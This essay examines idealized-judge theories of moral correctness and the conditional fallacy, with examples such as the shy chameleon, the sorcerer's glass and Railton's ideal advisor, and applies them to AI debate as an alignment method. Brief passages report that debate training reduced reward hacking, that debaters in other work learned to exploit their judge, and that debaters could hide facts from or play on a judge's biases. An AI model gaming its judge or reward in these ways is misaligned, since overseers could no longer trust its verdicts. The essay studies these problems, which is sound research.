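# The conditional fallacy in idealized-judge accounts of moral correctness, and what it means for AI debate

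## Idealized judges in ethics and in AI debate

Several theories in moral philosophy hold that an option is good or right because a person with better information and sounder reasoning than anyone actually has would favour it. The main worry about this idealized judge, called the conditional fallacy, is that making people informed and rational may change them, or their situation, so much that their verdict is no longer relevant to the original case. The same worry arises for AI debate, a method of training artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person who has heard the arguments picks the winner.

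### Value as what a judge would favour

Colour is the usual comparison. It is natural to think that a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, and some philosophers think goodness works in much the same way. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, writes both accounts in a single form. A thing is red if and only if it would seem red to normal observers who looked at it in standard circumstances. For goodness the form is this:

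*X is good if and only if fully informed and rational agents would desire X.*

Suikkanen also adds "and just because" to the "if and only if", since in an idealized-judge theory the judge's desire makes a thing good. A reliable wine critic, by contrast, might favour all the good wines and no others without making any of them good.

One reason to make value depend on somebody's response is metaphysical. Many philosophers doubt that the world contains moral facts beyond those that science and ordinary observation can discover, but they also want to say that moral judgements can be correct or mistaken. Ben-Moshe writes for readers who hold both views in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. People's responses are part of the natural world, so a theory that bases moral correctness on them doesn't need to add moral facts of a separate kind.

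Idealized-judge accounts also help explain why moral judgements motivate people. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, Michael Smith begins with three claims that each look true: a moral judgement expresses a belief, a person who makes one has some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. The claims are hard to reconcile because a belief about how things are does not usually bring a desire with it. They are easier to reconcile if the belief is about what one would desire, so that to think an act right is to think that one would favour it under suitable conditions. Smith calls this kind of account a dispositional theory of value.

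The words "under suitable conditions" introduce the idealization. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, observes that philosophers who build moral facts out of our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. An example from Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, shows why. A thirsty man wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted and will make him sick. If whatever he wants were good for him, drinking would be good for him, which it clearly is not. With more information, he would lose the desire. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, holds that the whole point of the extra information is to let a person respond to the option as it really is, whereas the thirsty man responds to a river he takes to be clean.

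Heathwood himself thinks the example proves less than it seems to. He argues that quenching the thirst is good in one respect, and that drinking is bad overall only because the sickness will frustrate so many of the man's other actual desires, so there is no need to appeal to an informed version of him. That is a fair reply about one man's welfare, where his other desires can outweigh the mistaken one. It looks less promising for moral correctness, where most of a community may share the same mistake. Ben-Moshe wants to allow for such collective mistakes as well as individual ones. He also points out that a theorist cannot simply define the ideal conditions as whatever conditions produce the right answers, since the judge's answers were supposed to explain what being right consists in.

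Three versions of the theory recur in the literature. Roderick Firth held in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer is so well informed about every non-moral fact that a plausible description of him will be, in a line Ben-Moshe quotes, "a partial description of God". Richard Brandt, whom Sobel lists among the defenders of informed desire, tied a person's good to what that person would want with full information. David Lewis proposed in a 1989 symposium paper, reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), that values are exactly those things we would tend to value if the conditions for valuing were ideal.

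These judges are hypothetical, and Ben-Moshe objects that Firth's observer is so unlike a human that it is unclear how we could learn his reactions, or why they should bind us if we did. AI researchers arrived at a similar idealized judge because they needed people's verdicts on questions that people find too hard.

### How a debate works

A common way to train an AI system is to have people rate its behaviour and to reward the system for high ratings. This stops working when the behaviour is too complicated for the raters to assess. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to get around the difficulty by having a second system look for the flaws that a person would miss. In its simplest form the game has five steps:

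1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may agree.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gets the reward at the loser's expense, so training pushes each system towards whatever makes it more likely to win.

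The systems improve by playing this game against each other many times, much as programs have learned to play Go. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judges' verdicts and replace them in most debates. After training, the system can stop at the second step and give its answer without a debate.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate the game with a choice of vacation. You ask where to go, and one AI system answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. You are the judge, and you know roughly what you like but not much about either place. Suppose Bali appeals to you because it sounds warmer. The system arguing for Alaska points out that your passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The system arguing for Bali replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The Alaska system has nothing to add, and you decide in favor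 of Bali.

In this exchange, you first favor Bali, switch to Alaska when the passport comes up, and return to Bali after the reply, now with better grounds. You might have felt ready to decide at each point, and a debate that ended one statement earlier would have sent you to Alaska by mistake. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when one of the debaters no longer expects to be able to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

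The exchange also leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice. The Alaska side might have said that Bali is too hot, and the Bali side might have answered that you prefer too hot to too cold. All the possible points and replies form a huge tree, and one debate follows a single path through it. The hope is that a strong debater would have taken a better path if there had been one, so its defeat is evidence about the rest of the tree. This inference fails with weak debaters, because both may have missed an important objection.

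Irving and colleagues support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they need. Let H be a judge who can carry out only quick calculations, the kind whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If the judge answers alone, the result is H(q), and the judge can settle only questions that are easy to compute (the class P). If one system may offer a supporting argument x, the answer is yes when there is an x for which H(q, x) says yes. That covers questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody has found them (the class NP). With an opponent who may make any reply y, the condition becomes

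∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or in words, some argument convinces the judge whatever the opponent says back. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect play reaches every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length and that computer scientists believe to be much larger than NP.

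So a limited judge can, in principle, reach correct answers far beyond what the judge could work out or even check alone. But the theorem assumes a judge chosen to suit the problem, and developers have to work with people as they are. Irving and colleagues present the theorem only as an analogy. Whether debate works with human judges depends on what they call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where it holds. Their first experiment used no people. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them.

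Evidence with human judges has come more slowly and is more modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know, then showed them a debate between two copies of a strong AI model and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Developers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which debate training reduced reward hacking (scoring well in ways the trainers did not intend), and other work from the same year in which the debaters learned to exploit their judge.

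The questions in Carro and colleagues' experiment have right answers that the experimenters know. Questions about what is good or worth doing mostly have no known answer to check against, and researchers have been cautious about using debate for them from the start. Irving and colleagues conceded that one could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where the judge may start with the wrong moral sentiments and hold on to them. Seven years later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, set out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It restricts the argument to technical research questions and excludes any that involve value judgements.

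### The answer people would give without their limitations

The comparison between debate and the philosophers' judge begins with a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell, which did address questions of value. The paper is about alignment, the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what humans want. The obvious method is to ask people many questions about what they want and train a system on their answers. Irving and Askell give four reasons why those answers will often be wrong.

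People have biases, both in reasoning and in ethics (favouring their own group, for instance), and their quick answers tend to reflect these biases more than careful thought. They also lack knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may depend on details of medicine and law they have never learned. Their ability to reason is limited too, and no one can work out the best transit system for a city in an afternoon, or perhaps at all. Finally, the correct answer is sometimes local to a community. Irving and Askell's example is a trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be the right thing to do in one community but not in another, so the way to find out is to ask people who have played there what a trustee should return.

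In all these cases, Irving and Askell write, a right answer still exists as a meaningful concept even if the person cannot supply it. They suppose that someone points out the person's biases in a way that helps the person avoid them, and that the person has all the knowledge in the world and can think for as long as they like. Alignment, they suggest, could mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, though philosophers more often use that term for the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

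This is recognisably the same judge as in the basic form. Firth also requires all the knowledge in the world, and freedom from bias with unlimited time to think is a generous reading of "rational". As in Brandt's theory, the judge is the person whose values are in question, not an impartial stranger. One difference is that Irving and Askell are defining alignment. They leave open whether some actions are good in an objective sense that most people fail to recognise, saying only that nobody can yet train an AI system on that kind of goodness. Another is that the three improvements they imagine match only the first three of their reasons. Where correctness is local, more knowledge and more time do not obviously help unless the knowledge includes what the community expects, and then it matters a good deal which community the person is thinking about.

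Debate is a way to approximate this judge with an ordinary person. The debaters do the thinking and supply the facts, and each has an incentive to expose any bias the other is exploiting. Irving and Askell do not assume that this will work. They describe debate as an amplifier. It improves the judgment of someone who is willing to give up a bias once it is revealed, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward the debaters for confirming it. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes, and they do not know which side of it most people are on.

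They also have a deeper doubt, about the target more than the method. It is unclear, they say, whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans. They cite Sugden, who denies that a human being is "a neoclassically rational entity" inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If there were such an entity, everyone who properly removed the limitations would find the same judgements underneath. If people's judgements come instead from a tangle of processes in which reasoning plays a restricted part, the result may depend on which limitations are removed, and in what order. The phrase "the answer they would give" might then refer to several answers, or none.

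Even if there is a single answer, it is unclear whose verdict it would be. Lewis defined values as what "we" would be disposed to value, and he listed "Who are 'we'?" among the questions the definition raises. Irving and Askell write mainly about the values of one individual because this problem is already hard enough, and they expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing even at reflective equilibrium. But even one individual can give more than one verdict. The unaided judge liked the idea of Bali before hearing about passports, and the AI-informed judge is the same person after hearing two AI systems argue. Training rewards the answers that persuade the AI-informed judge. The people who use the finished system then receive those answers without the debate, and most of them will never have heard the arguments, so it is unclear whether the verdict is in any sense theirs.

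## The conditional fallacy and attempts to reword the conditional

Applying a verdict given after a debate to people who never heard the debate is one case of a more general problem. Philosophers often try to explain what a thing is like by describing what would happen to it under some condition. In 1978, Robert Shope found a mistake in many of these explanations and named it the "conditional fallacy". According to the philosophy blog post *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006), Shope's idea is that bringing the condition about might have a confounding influence on the case.

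Shope found the mistake in many areas of philosophy, but Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, notes that he did not discuss theories on which a person's reasons depend on the person's desires. Robert Johnson did so in 1999, and Hyun, in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, borrows Johnson's diagnosis, which is that the theorist overlooks dependencies between the parts of the analysis. The analysis has this general form:

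*X is F if and only if, if condition C held, X would get response R.*

Whoever proposes such a formula thinks the response depends on whether X is F. But C might also change whether X is F, or change the person who responds. Or the response, once it occurs, might change X. In any of these cases, one side of the "if and only if" can be true while the other is false.

An idealized-judge theory can't treat such a mismatch as a harmless exception. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, grants that simple conditionals often hold as rough generalizations, since most fragile things would break if you hit them. But a theory of the nature of fragility or goodness has to cover every case, and Lewis points out that a single counterexample refutes it.

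### How the condition changes the case

Mark Johnston imagined a shy chameleon that sits on a leaf and stays green as long as nobody is watching. When people look at it, it blushes and turns red. Suikkanen uses the chameleon against the account of redness:

*The chameleon is red if and only if, if normal observers looked at it in daylight, it would look red to them.*

The right-hand side is true because looking at the chameleon would turn it red, and the left-hand side is false because the unwatched chameleon is green. The observers correctly see the chameleon's colour when they look, but they cannot infer from it what colour the chameleon was before they came. Suikkanen's parallel moral example is a squash player who has just lost and would hit his opponent if he tried to shake hands, although a calm and rational version of him could shake hands safely.

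Often the condition alters the judge instead. Sobel's example, which Robertson takes up, is a person who lacks some information and would benefit from having it. The simplest theory of reasons, which Robertson calls naive subjectivism, gives this account of her:

*She has reason to seek the information if and only if, if she were fully informed and fully rational, she would be motivated to seek it.*

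This time the left-hand side is true and the right-hand side is false. She has a reason to go to the library, but her fully informed self already knows what is in the books and has no motive to go. Johnson's example works in the same way. A man suffers from delusions and has reason to see a psychiatrist:

*He has reason to see a psychiatrist if and only if, if he were fully rational, he would be motivated to see one.*

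If a man with delusions were fully rational, he would not have them, and so would have no motive to seek treatment. The theory therefore implies that he has no reason to seek treatment even while he has delusions.

The judge's idealized state can also make the right-hand side true when the left-hand side is false. As *dispositions and counterfactual* observes, my idealized self would believe "I am ideal", but it does not follow that I ought to believe it.

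Cases of ignorance and delusion are much harder to dismiss as curiosities than the rare blushing chameleon, because ignorance and irrationality are exactly what the idealization is supposed to remove. Many things, such as textbooks, second opinions, medical treatment and rules against acting in anger, are good for people only because of some limitation they have, and an idealized judge has no use for them. The theory therefore goes wrong wherever something's value depends on a defect that the idealization removes, and the more thoroughly a theorist idealizes, the more of these errors there will be.

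Requiring less of the judge partly solves the problem. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. Robertson points out that this requires only relevant information, not all information. The person who needs the library may know that she is ignorant, and can decide to go there for that reason.

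But Robertson also gives a case in which deliberating soundly about even one matter changes what a person has reason to do. Emma has a brain condition that makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would correct it, but the same pill causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma surely has a reason to take the pill. A version of her who deliberated soundly about it would rightly refuse, because the pill would cause that version extreme and eternal pain. Robertson calls the case contrived and leaves open whether Williams has an answer to it.

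In Hyun's example, which doesn't involve a pill, Mrs. Prideful realizes that she is dealing with someone far more rational than she is. This realization removes all her ordinary motives, even the motive to eat when she is hungry. If we infer her reasons from the motives she would have after this encounter, we have to conclude that she has no reason to eat. Yet her motives changed because of whom she encountered, not because she learned anything new about food. Someone who judges a debate between two very capable AI systems is in a similar position.

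### Putting the condition in a proviso

Suikkanen distinguishes local repairs, which work for one property (Michael Smith's "advice model" of goodness is an example), from general repairs that reword every formula of this kind. Crispin Wright proposed a general one in 1992. He moved the condition to the front of the whole formula and called the result a provisional equation:

*If C held, then X would be F if and only if it would get response R.*

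Wright's formula compares the chameleon's colour under observation with how it would look under observation, whereas the old formula used its colour now. If people were watching, the chameleon would be red and would look red, so the two sides agree and the chameleon is no longer a counterexample. Neither is the information-seeker, because if she were fully informed, she would have neither a reason nor a motive to go to the library.

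But the equation no longer implies anything about the chameleon alone on its leaf, or about the woman while she is still ignorant. Suppose we accept it and then find out how a judge would respond. We can reason as follows:

1. If C held, X would be F if and only if it would get response R.
2. If C held, X would get response R.
3. Therefore, if C held, X would be F.

We wanted to know whether X is F now, when C does not hold. To answer that, we need a further premise, that C's holding would make no difference to whether X is F. This premise is false of the chameleon, and whether it is true in other cases is the question the conditional fallacy raised. Wright therefore avoids the false answers by giving no answer in the cases that caused the problem.

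This matters little for colours. Daylight and people with normal eyesight are common, so the condition often holds, and we have good grounds to think that tomatoes stay red when we leave the room. But nobody has ever been fully informed and perfectly rational, so a provisional equation for goodness covers no actual case, and anyone who applies it to real life relies on the extra premise every time.

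It also matters how we read the "if" at the front of Wright's formula. In elementary logic, a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true whatever comes after it. On that reading, "if a fully informed judge is looking at the sky, there are eight planets if and only if the judge likes cheese" is true because there is no such judge, and absurd theories of any subject would pass the test. We have to read the formula as a claim about how things would be if the condition held, and require that it not be true merely because no case meets the condition.

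For debate, the corresponding equation is that if a judge has heard a proper debate, an answer is right if and only if the judge favours it. Even if this is true, it doesn't cover a user who hasn't heard the debate. A developer who gives this user the judge's answer assumes that hearing the debate would not change which answer is right for the user.

Eline Gundersen found a further gap in Wright's repair. The proviso takes care of changes that the condition brings about, since they have already happened by the time we compare the two sides, but not of changes that the response brings about. A made-up case shows how this could go. A beach is good for a quiet swim, and a travel writer whose tastes everybody follows is deciding what she thinks of it. Her considering it disturbs nothing. The provisional equation is:

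*If the writer were considering the beach, it would be good for a quiet swim if and only if she favoured it.*

The equation fails whatever the writer decides. If she favours the beach, crowds arrive, so the left-hand side is false while the right-hand side is true. If she foresees the crowds and decides against the beach, it stays quiet, so the left-hand side is true while the right-hand side is false. An AI system that gives a million users the same tip is in much the same position.

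One could reply that the writer favoured the beach as it was before anyone heard her opinion. That may rescue the equation as a claim about the past, but people who act on her verdict will find the beach crowded. Gundersen considered two ways to resist such counterexamples, found both insufficient, and concluded that defenders of provisional equations still face a challenge. In a later paper, *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* (2013), Gundersen was more hopeful about response-based accounts in general, but based this on a different repair.

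### Holding the basis fixed

Lewis kept the conditional where it was and added a condition to its "if" part. His subject was dispositions, properties like fragility or solubility that a thing can have without ever showing them. C. B. Martin had refuted the obvious kind of analysis, such as the claim that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if you hit it. His counterexample was an imaginary machine, the electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live at the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is not live, yet it would carry current if a conductor touched it. The machine can also work in reverse, shutting off a live wire at the moment of contact. Lewis remarks that if we allow this reverse version a little time to react, it could be an ordinary circuit breaker.

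In Lewis's example, a sorcerer takes a liking to a fragile glass. He leaves the glass as it is and watches, ready to cast a spell that will toughen it as soon as anyone hits it.

*The glass is fragile if and only if, if you hit it, it would break.*

The left-hand side is true and the right-hand side is false. The protected glass is fragile, since it is an exact duplicate of other glasses from the same production line, and those are fragile. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as you tested it. The lack of a disposition can also be finkish. The chameleon, for example, has no disposition to look red until somebody looks.

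Lewis holds that the glass is fragile because of some property B of the glass itself that would combine with the blow to cause the breaking. The sorcerer's spell works by removing B, so we should ask what would happen if you hit the glass and it kept B. Cheng's *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* spells out the result for fragility. Something is fragile at a given time if and only if it has some intrinsic property B at that time such that, if you hit it and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together cause it to break, without any other intrinsic property of the thing having to contribute.

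Schlosser explains in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that the analysis handles finkish cases in both directions. The sorcerer's glass has B now, and it would break if it were struck and kept B, so it is fragile. A tough plastic cup that the sorcerer would turn brittle at the first blow has no such property yet, so it is not fragile. The glass would not break if you hit it, because the sorcerer would remove B. It can still be true that the glass would break if you hit it and it kept B, because this second conditional describes a situation further from the way things are.

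*Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* mentions a similar repair for concepts that depend on people's responses, but does not discuss it in detail. A version for an idealized judge might be that an option is good for a person if and only if she now has some values B such that, if she became fully informed and kept B, she would favour the option because of B. Its appeal is that it excludes a verdict she would reach only because the process of informing her had replaced her values, as brainwashing might.

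The information-seeker is still a problem. Her motive for going to the library depends on her ignorance as well as her values, so we would have to hold her ignorance fixed too, and nobody can be fully informed and still ignorant. We would have to imagine a contradiction, not just something unlikely as with the sorcerer's glass. The standard theory of conditionals counts any conditional with a contradictory "if" part as true, so the conditional can't distinguish what she has reason to do from what she doesn't. The deluded man raises the same problem, since he can't become fully rational and keep his delusions.

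Lewis also describes a case in which the simple analysis gives the right answer by luck. A glass is fragile because of one property, and a blow would remove that property but immediately supply another that also leads to breaking. The glass is fragile and would break if you hit it, so both sides of the analysis are true, but the breaking would not display the fragility that the glass had before the blow.

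Verdicts can also agree even when they rest on different values. The judge in the vacation debate initially liked Bali because it sounded warmer, and ended by choosing Bali. Suppose a longer debate had led the judge to stop caring about warmth and start caring about prestige. The judge might still have chosen Bali, but for a reason that had nothing to do with what they valued at the start. The agreement between the unaided judge and the AI-informed judge would hide this change. So even if a researcher finds that a debate left most verdicts unchanged, the debate may still have changed the judges' values.

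Other cases are counterexamples even to Lewis's repaired analysis. Schlosser describes a sorcerer who would not change the glass but would cover it with a protective coating when you hit it. The glass would keep B and not break, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is not fragile. Philosophers call this masking. In the reverse case, called mimicking, an iron cooking pot has a grenade attached that would go off if the pot were knocked. The pot would break, and it would keep its intrinsic properties until it did, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is fragile.

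A judge's values are open to both kinds of interference. A judge whose values are intact may vote against them because a debater hid the relevant fact in technical detail. Another judge may vote in line with her values only because she liked the winning debater's manner.

Lewis suggested that we could describe the blow more precisely to exclude coatings and the like. Schlosser finds the published arguments against this strategy convincing and reports a consensus that masking remains an open problem for Lewis's analysis. *Minkish dispositions* argues that familiar cases without sorcerers also refute the analysis. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, assesses possible defences.

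Schlosser's own proposal replaces "if it kept B" with the condition that whether the glass has B must not depend on whether you hit it, except that the breaking itself may destroy B. For a debate, the equivalent condition would be that what the judge values does not depend on whether the debate takes place. Experimenters could at least test that by comparing what people value with and without a debate.

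### Changing the other terms

Johnston's solution, one of three that *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* examines, puts the disposition into the account explicitly. A thing is red if and only if it is *disposed* to look red to normal observers in standard conditions. The unwatched chameleon would acquire this disposition only when someone looked, so both sides of the biconditional are false, as they should be. Wright's equation gives no answer in this case. However, Johnston's account doesn't explain what a disposition is, and explaining it with the simple conditional brings back the original problem. The alternatives are to rely on Lewis's analysis, or an improved version of it, or to accept Martin's view that dispositions are basic features of the world.

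Dispositional accounts can also handle a condition that changes the observer. Saul Kripke imagined "killer yellow", a shade that instantly kills anyone who sees it, so nothing of that shade ever looks yellow to anyone. Lewis answers that a killer-yellow disc could still be disposed to look yellow to people as they are before they see it, even though that disposition never manifests.

If we apply Johnston's wording to values, we can say that going to the library is good because it is disposed to appeal to the ignorant woman as she is now. But then the polluted river is also good, because it is disposed to appeal to the thirsty man as he is now, and philosophers introduced the idealized judge to discount his response. A theory of colour can treat any change in the observer as an accident and ignore it, whereas an idealized-judge theory of value requires the judge to change, and Johnston's wording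 doesn't specify which parts of that change to keep.

Simon Blackburn's approach, called "elasticity", relies on the looseness of terms in the formula like "normal observers" and "standard circumstances", which can stretch to fit an awkward case. Gundersen prefers a more definite repair, which makes the favourable conditions relative, so that they can differ from case to case. Daylight is good for judging the colour of a tomato but bad for judging the colour of unexposed photographic paper, which it darkens. A hidden camera might be the right way to judge the colour of a shy chameleon. Gundersen concludes that philosophers can defend response-based accounts against the conditional fallacy.

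That seems right for colours, where we can use chemistry and zoology to work out which conditions interfere with what we are looking at. It is less clear that the method carries over to values. We would want the judge of the trip to the library to know that the trip would be useful but not yet know what the books contain. We would want the judge of the visit to the psychiatrist to be lucid enough to recognise his delusions but still have them. We can describe a suitable judge for each case, but we seem to be working backwards from answers we already had. Ben-Moshe's warning against defining the ideal conditions as whatever produces the right answers applies here.

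### Whether any rewording could be enough

Dever, Bonevac and Sosa (2006), in *The conditional fallacy*, deny that finkish cases provide a general recipe for refuting conditional analyses. They trace the counterexamples partly to strong centering, an assumption about conditionals. On the standard theory, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when, among the possible situations where A holds, B holds in those most similar to the actual one. Strong centering adds that no other situation is as similar to the actual one as the actual one is to itself.

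It follows that if A is true, the conditional's truth depends only on what actually happens. If you are hitting the sorcerer's glass right now and it is not breaking, the conditional is false, even if the glass would have broken in almost any similar situation. Dever and colleagues suggest investigating a "neighborhood" conditional that gives up some of the usual assumptions.

Their caution about counterexamples is reasonable. Edmund Gettier refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but that did not prove that no list of conditions could define knowledge. Likewise, the sorcerer example refutes only one conditional analysis of fragility. But a new conditional would probably help analyses of fragility more than idealized-judge accounts. It might let us disregard the sorcerer, since most situations like ours have no sorcerer in them, whereas a fully informed person has nothing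 left to find out in any situation, however different from ours.

Even a conditional that was true in exactly the right cases would not be enough to support an idealized-judge theory, because such conditionals are easy to find. For any claim that is true in at least one possible situation and false in at least two, there is provably a non-trivial conditional that is true in exactly the same situations, provided that one is free to choose which situations count as similar. "Harvard has fewer than 20,000 students", for example, matches "if Harvard had exactly 100 employees who were not students, its students and those employees together would number fewer than 20,100". Nobody would infer that Harvard has fewer than 20,000 students *because* of what would be true if it had 100 such employees. Idealized-judge theories do make this kind of claim, since they hold that things are good because the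 judge would favour them. A defender who found a wording with no counterexamples would still have to explain why the response a person would have after information had changed her should settle what is good for her as she actually is.

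## Letting the idealized person advise the actual one

The most popular reply to the conditional fallacy is to ask what the idealized person would want her actual self to do, rather than what she would want to do herself. A fully informed woman has no motive to go to the library, but she can still see that her ignorant self should go. Theories of this kind are called ideal-advisor theories.

### From setting an example to giving advice

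Peter Railton worked out the best-known version. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, wanted to explain what it is for something to be good for a person, leaving aside whether it is morally good. He starts with an actual person, A, some of whose desires come from ignorance or confusion. He then imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and no failures in fitting means to ends. A+ tells us what he would want himself to want if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances:

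*X is good for A if and only if, if A were fully informed and rational, he would want his actual self to want X.*

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make the dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this and knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear liquids, but he would still want to want them if he were in Lonnie's place. Another traveller, Tad, has the same complaint, happens to want clear liquids, and recovers. Railton thinks we can explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants fitted his interests and Lonnie's didn't.

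Henry Sidgwick's simpler approach, in the nineteenth century, was to ask what A+ wants for himself. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, argues that this goes wrong even when nobody is seeking information. My fully informed self has a refined palate and may pay a great deal for a complex wine that tastes to me just like the cheap one. The expensive wine is not much better for me if I can't tell the difference. Sobel says idealization turns us into "such different creatures" that it would be surprising if the same things were good for both. If we ask A+ for advice instead, he can tell me to buy the cheap bottle even though he would choose the expensive one for himself.

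Michael Smith treated reasons for action similarly. He distinguished the evaluating world, in which a person is fully rational and forms wishes, from the evaluated world, in which he is as he actually is. The standard on the *example model* is what the rational person wishes to do himself, while on the *advice model* it is what he wishes his actual self to do in the evaluated world.

Smith illustrates the difference with the angry squash player from the last section, a character he adapted from Gary Watson. The example model gives this account of him:

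*He has reason to walk over and shake hands if and only if, if he were fully rational, he would want to walk over and shake hands.*

A fully rational loser would want to shake hands, so the right-hand side is true and the model implies that the actual player has a reason to walk over. But if he walks over, he will hit his opponent. The advice model has a different right-hand side:

*He has reason to walk over and shake hands if and only if, if he were fully rational, he would want his actual self to walk over and shake hands.*

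This is false because the advisor knows what would happen. He would want the player to leave the court without a word and calm down, so the player has reason to do that.

The advice model also gives the right answer in the other cases. The deluded man's advisor would want him to see a psychiatrist. *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances* (Sušnik 2017) discusses a man who keeps making logical mistakes and could take a logic course. His ideal self has no use for the course but would advise him to take it. The model even seems to handle Emma's case, since a version of her who could deliberate soundly would refuse the pill for herself and recommend it to Emma.

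The advice model gets these cases right because it idealizes only the judge and leaves the situation being judged unchanged, much as a hidden camera shows the shy chameleon without disturbing it. The player is still angry, so he still has a reason to stay away. The example model makes the player himself rational, which removes his anger and, with it, that reason. The advice model also improves on Wright's provisional equation, which did not cover people who are not ideal. Southwood's *Contractualism for Us As We Are* applies the same idea to agreements between idealized people.

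Railton's wording needs a correction, which Sobel suggests in a footnote. Suppose an insomniac falls asleep only when he wants to stay awake. His advisor would want him to want to stay awake, but sleep is what is good for him. Sobel proposes asking instead what kind of life the advisor wants the person to have, which removes the problem.

### Reasons that disappear with ignorance

Separating the advisor from the person advised lets us describe reasons that only one of them has. Sobel calls a reason *fragile* if A has it and A+ lacks it. He imagines a food with such a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried it once but don't want to try it again. If you have never eaten it, you have a reason to. Your advisor has eaten it and so has no such reason, but would still tell you to try it. Sobel suspects that fragile reasons are common, since idealizing a person changes them so drastically.

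A *superfragile* reason is one that you cannot have and be motivated by at the same time. Sobel thinks the food might be an example of this too. Before you taste it, you have a reason to try it but can't appreciate what it tastes like, and by the time you can, the reason is gone.

Sobel uses these cases against Bernard Williams, who held that if you have a reason to do something, it must be possible for you to do it for that reason. On an advisor account, there may be no version of you who both has the reason and acts on it. Because Sobel thinks advisor accounts are the best desire-based theories of reasons, he concludes that people who want to base reasons on desires, as Williams did, should give up this requirement.

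Robertson replies that the advisor doesn't need to have eaten the food. It may be enough for him to be relevantly informed, here by knowing that the food has a singular taste and that you have never tried it. You could know this too, and it could move you to try the food. Likewise, an advisor could recognise that you are ignorant about something while sharing your ignorance.

She also finds a logical gap in Sobel's argument. Williams claims that if you actually have a reason, there is some possible situation in which you act on it after sound deliberation. He doesn't require you to have the reason in that situation. So Williams could be right even if you could never have a certain reason and be moved by it at the same time. Similarly, someone who is standing could be sitting, although nobody could do both at once.

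Robertson answers that we can't simply stipulate that there could be a food whose singular taste you can discover only by eating it. She mentions a more tempting case, which she recalls Harry Frankfurt suggesting. Perhaps only people who have raised a child can see that doing so is valuable. She is sympathetic to this thought but believes it is strictly false. I think she is right that a childless person can be moved by the bare fact that they would be glad to have raised a child. But they would have to take this fact on trust from someone whom parenthood has changed, and they may reasonably wonder whether that person's gladness is a guide to what is good for them now.

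So fragile reasons don't refute Williams, and Robertson's own case of Emma threatens his view more than the food example does. Robertson's point about relevant information also helps the advice model, because an advisor who needs to know less will differ less from the person advised. It is easy to say what is relevant to trying a food, but harder to say what is relevant to choosing a career or answering a moral question, where the relevant facts may include what it is like to live in ways one has never lived.

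Another difficulty, raised by Robert Johnson, is that the advice model connects reasons to advice but not to motivation. He describes a deluded man who wakes up believing he is James Bond. The man's ideal self would advise him to get medical help, but he has no motive to get it because he can't recognise that anything is wrong. He might end up in hospital for some other reason, but his delusion can't be his reason for going. Idealized-judge theories were appealing partly because they explained why moral judgements motivate people, and the advice model gets the right verdict here by loosening the connection between judgement and motivation.

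### Why the advisor's wishes should count

The advice model keeps the actual person's situation as it is but still changes the judge. If we doubt that an informed self's choices for itself are relevant to us, we can also doubt that its wishes for us are relevant.

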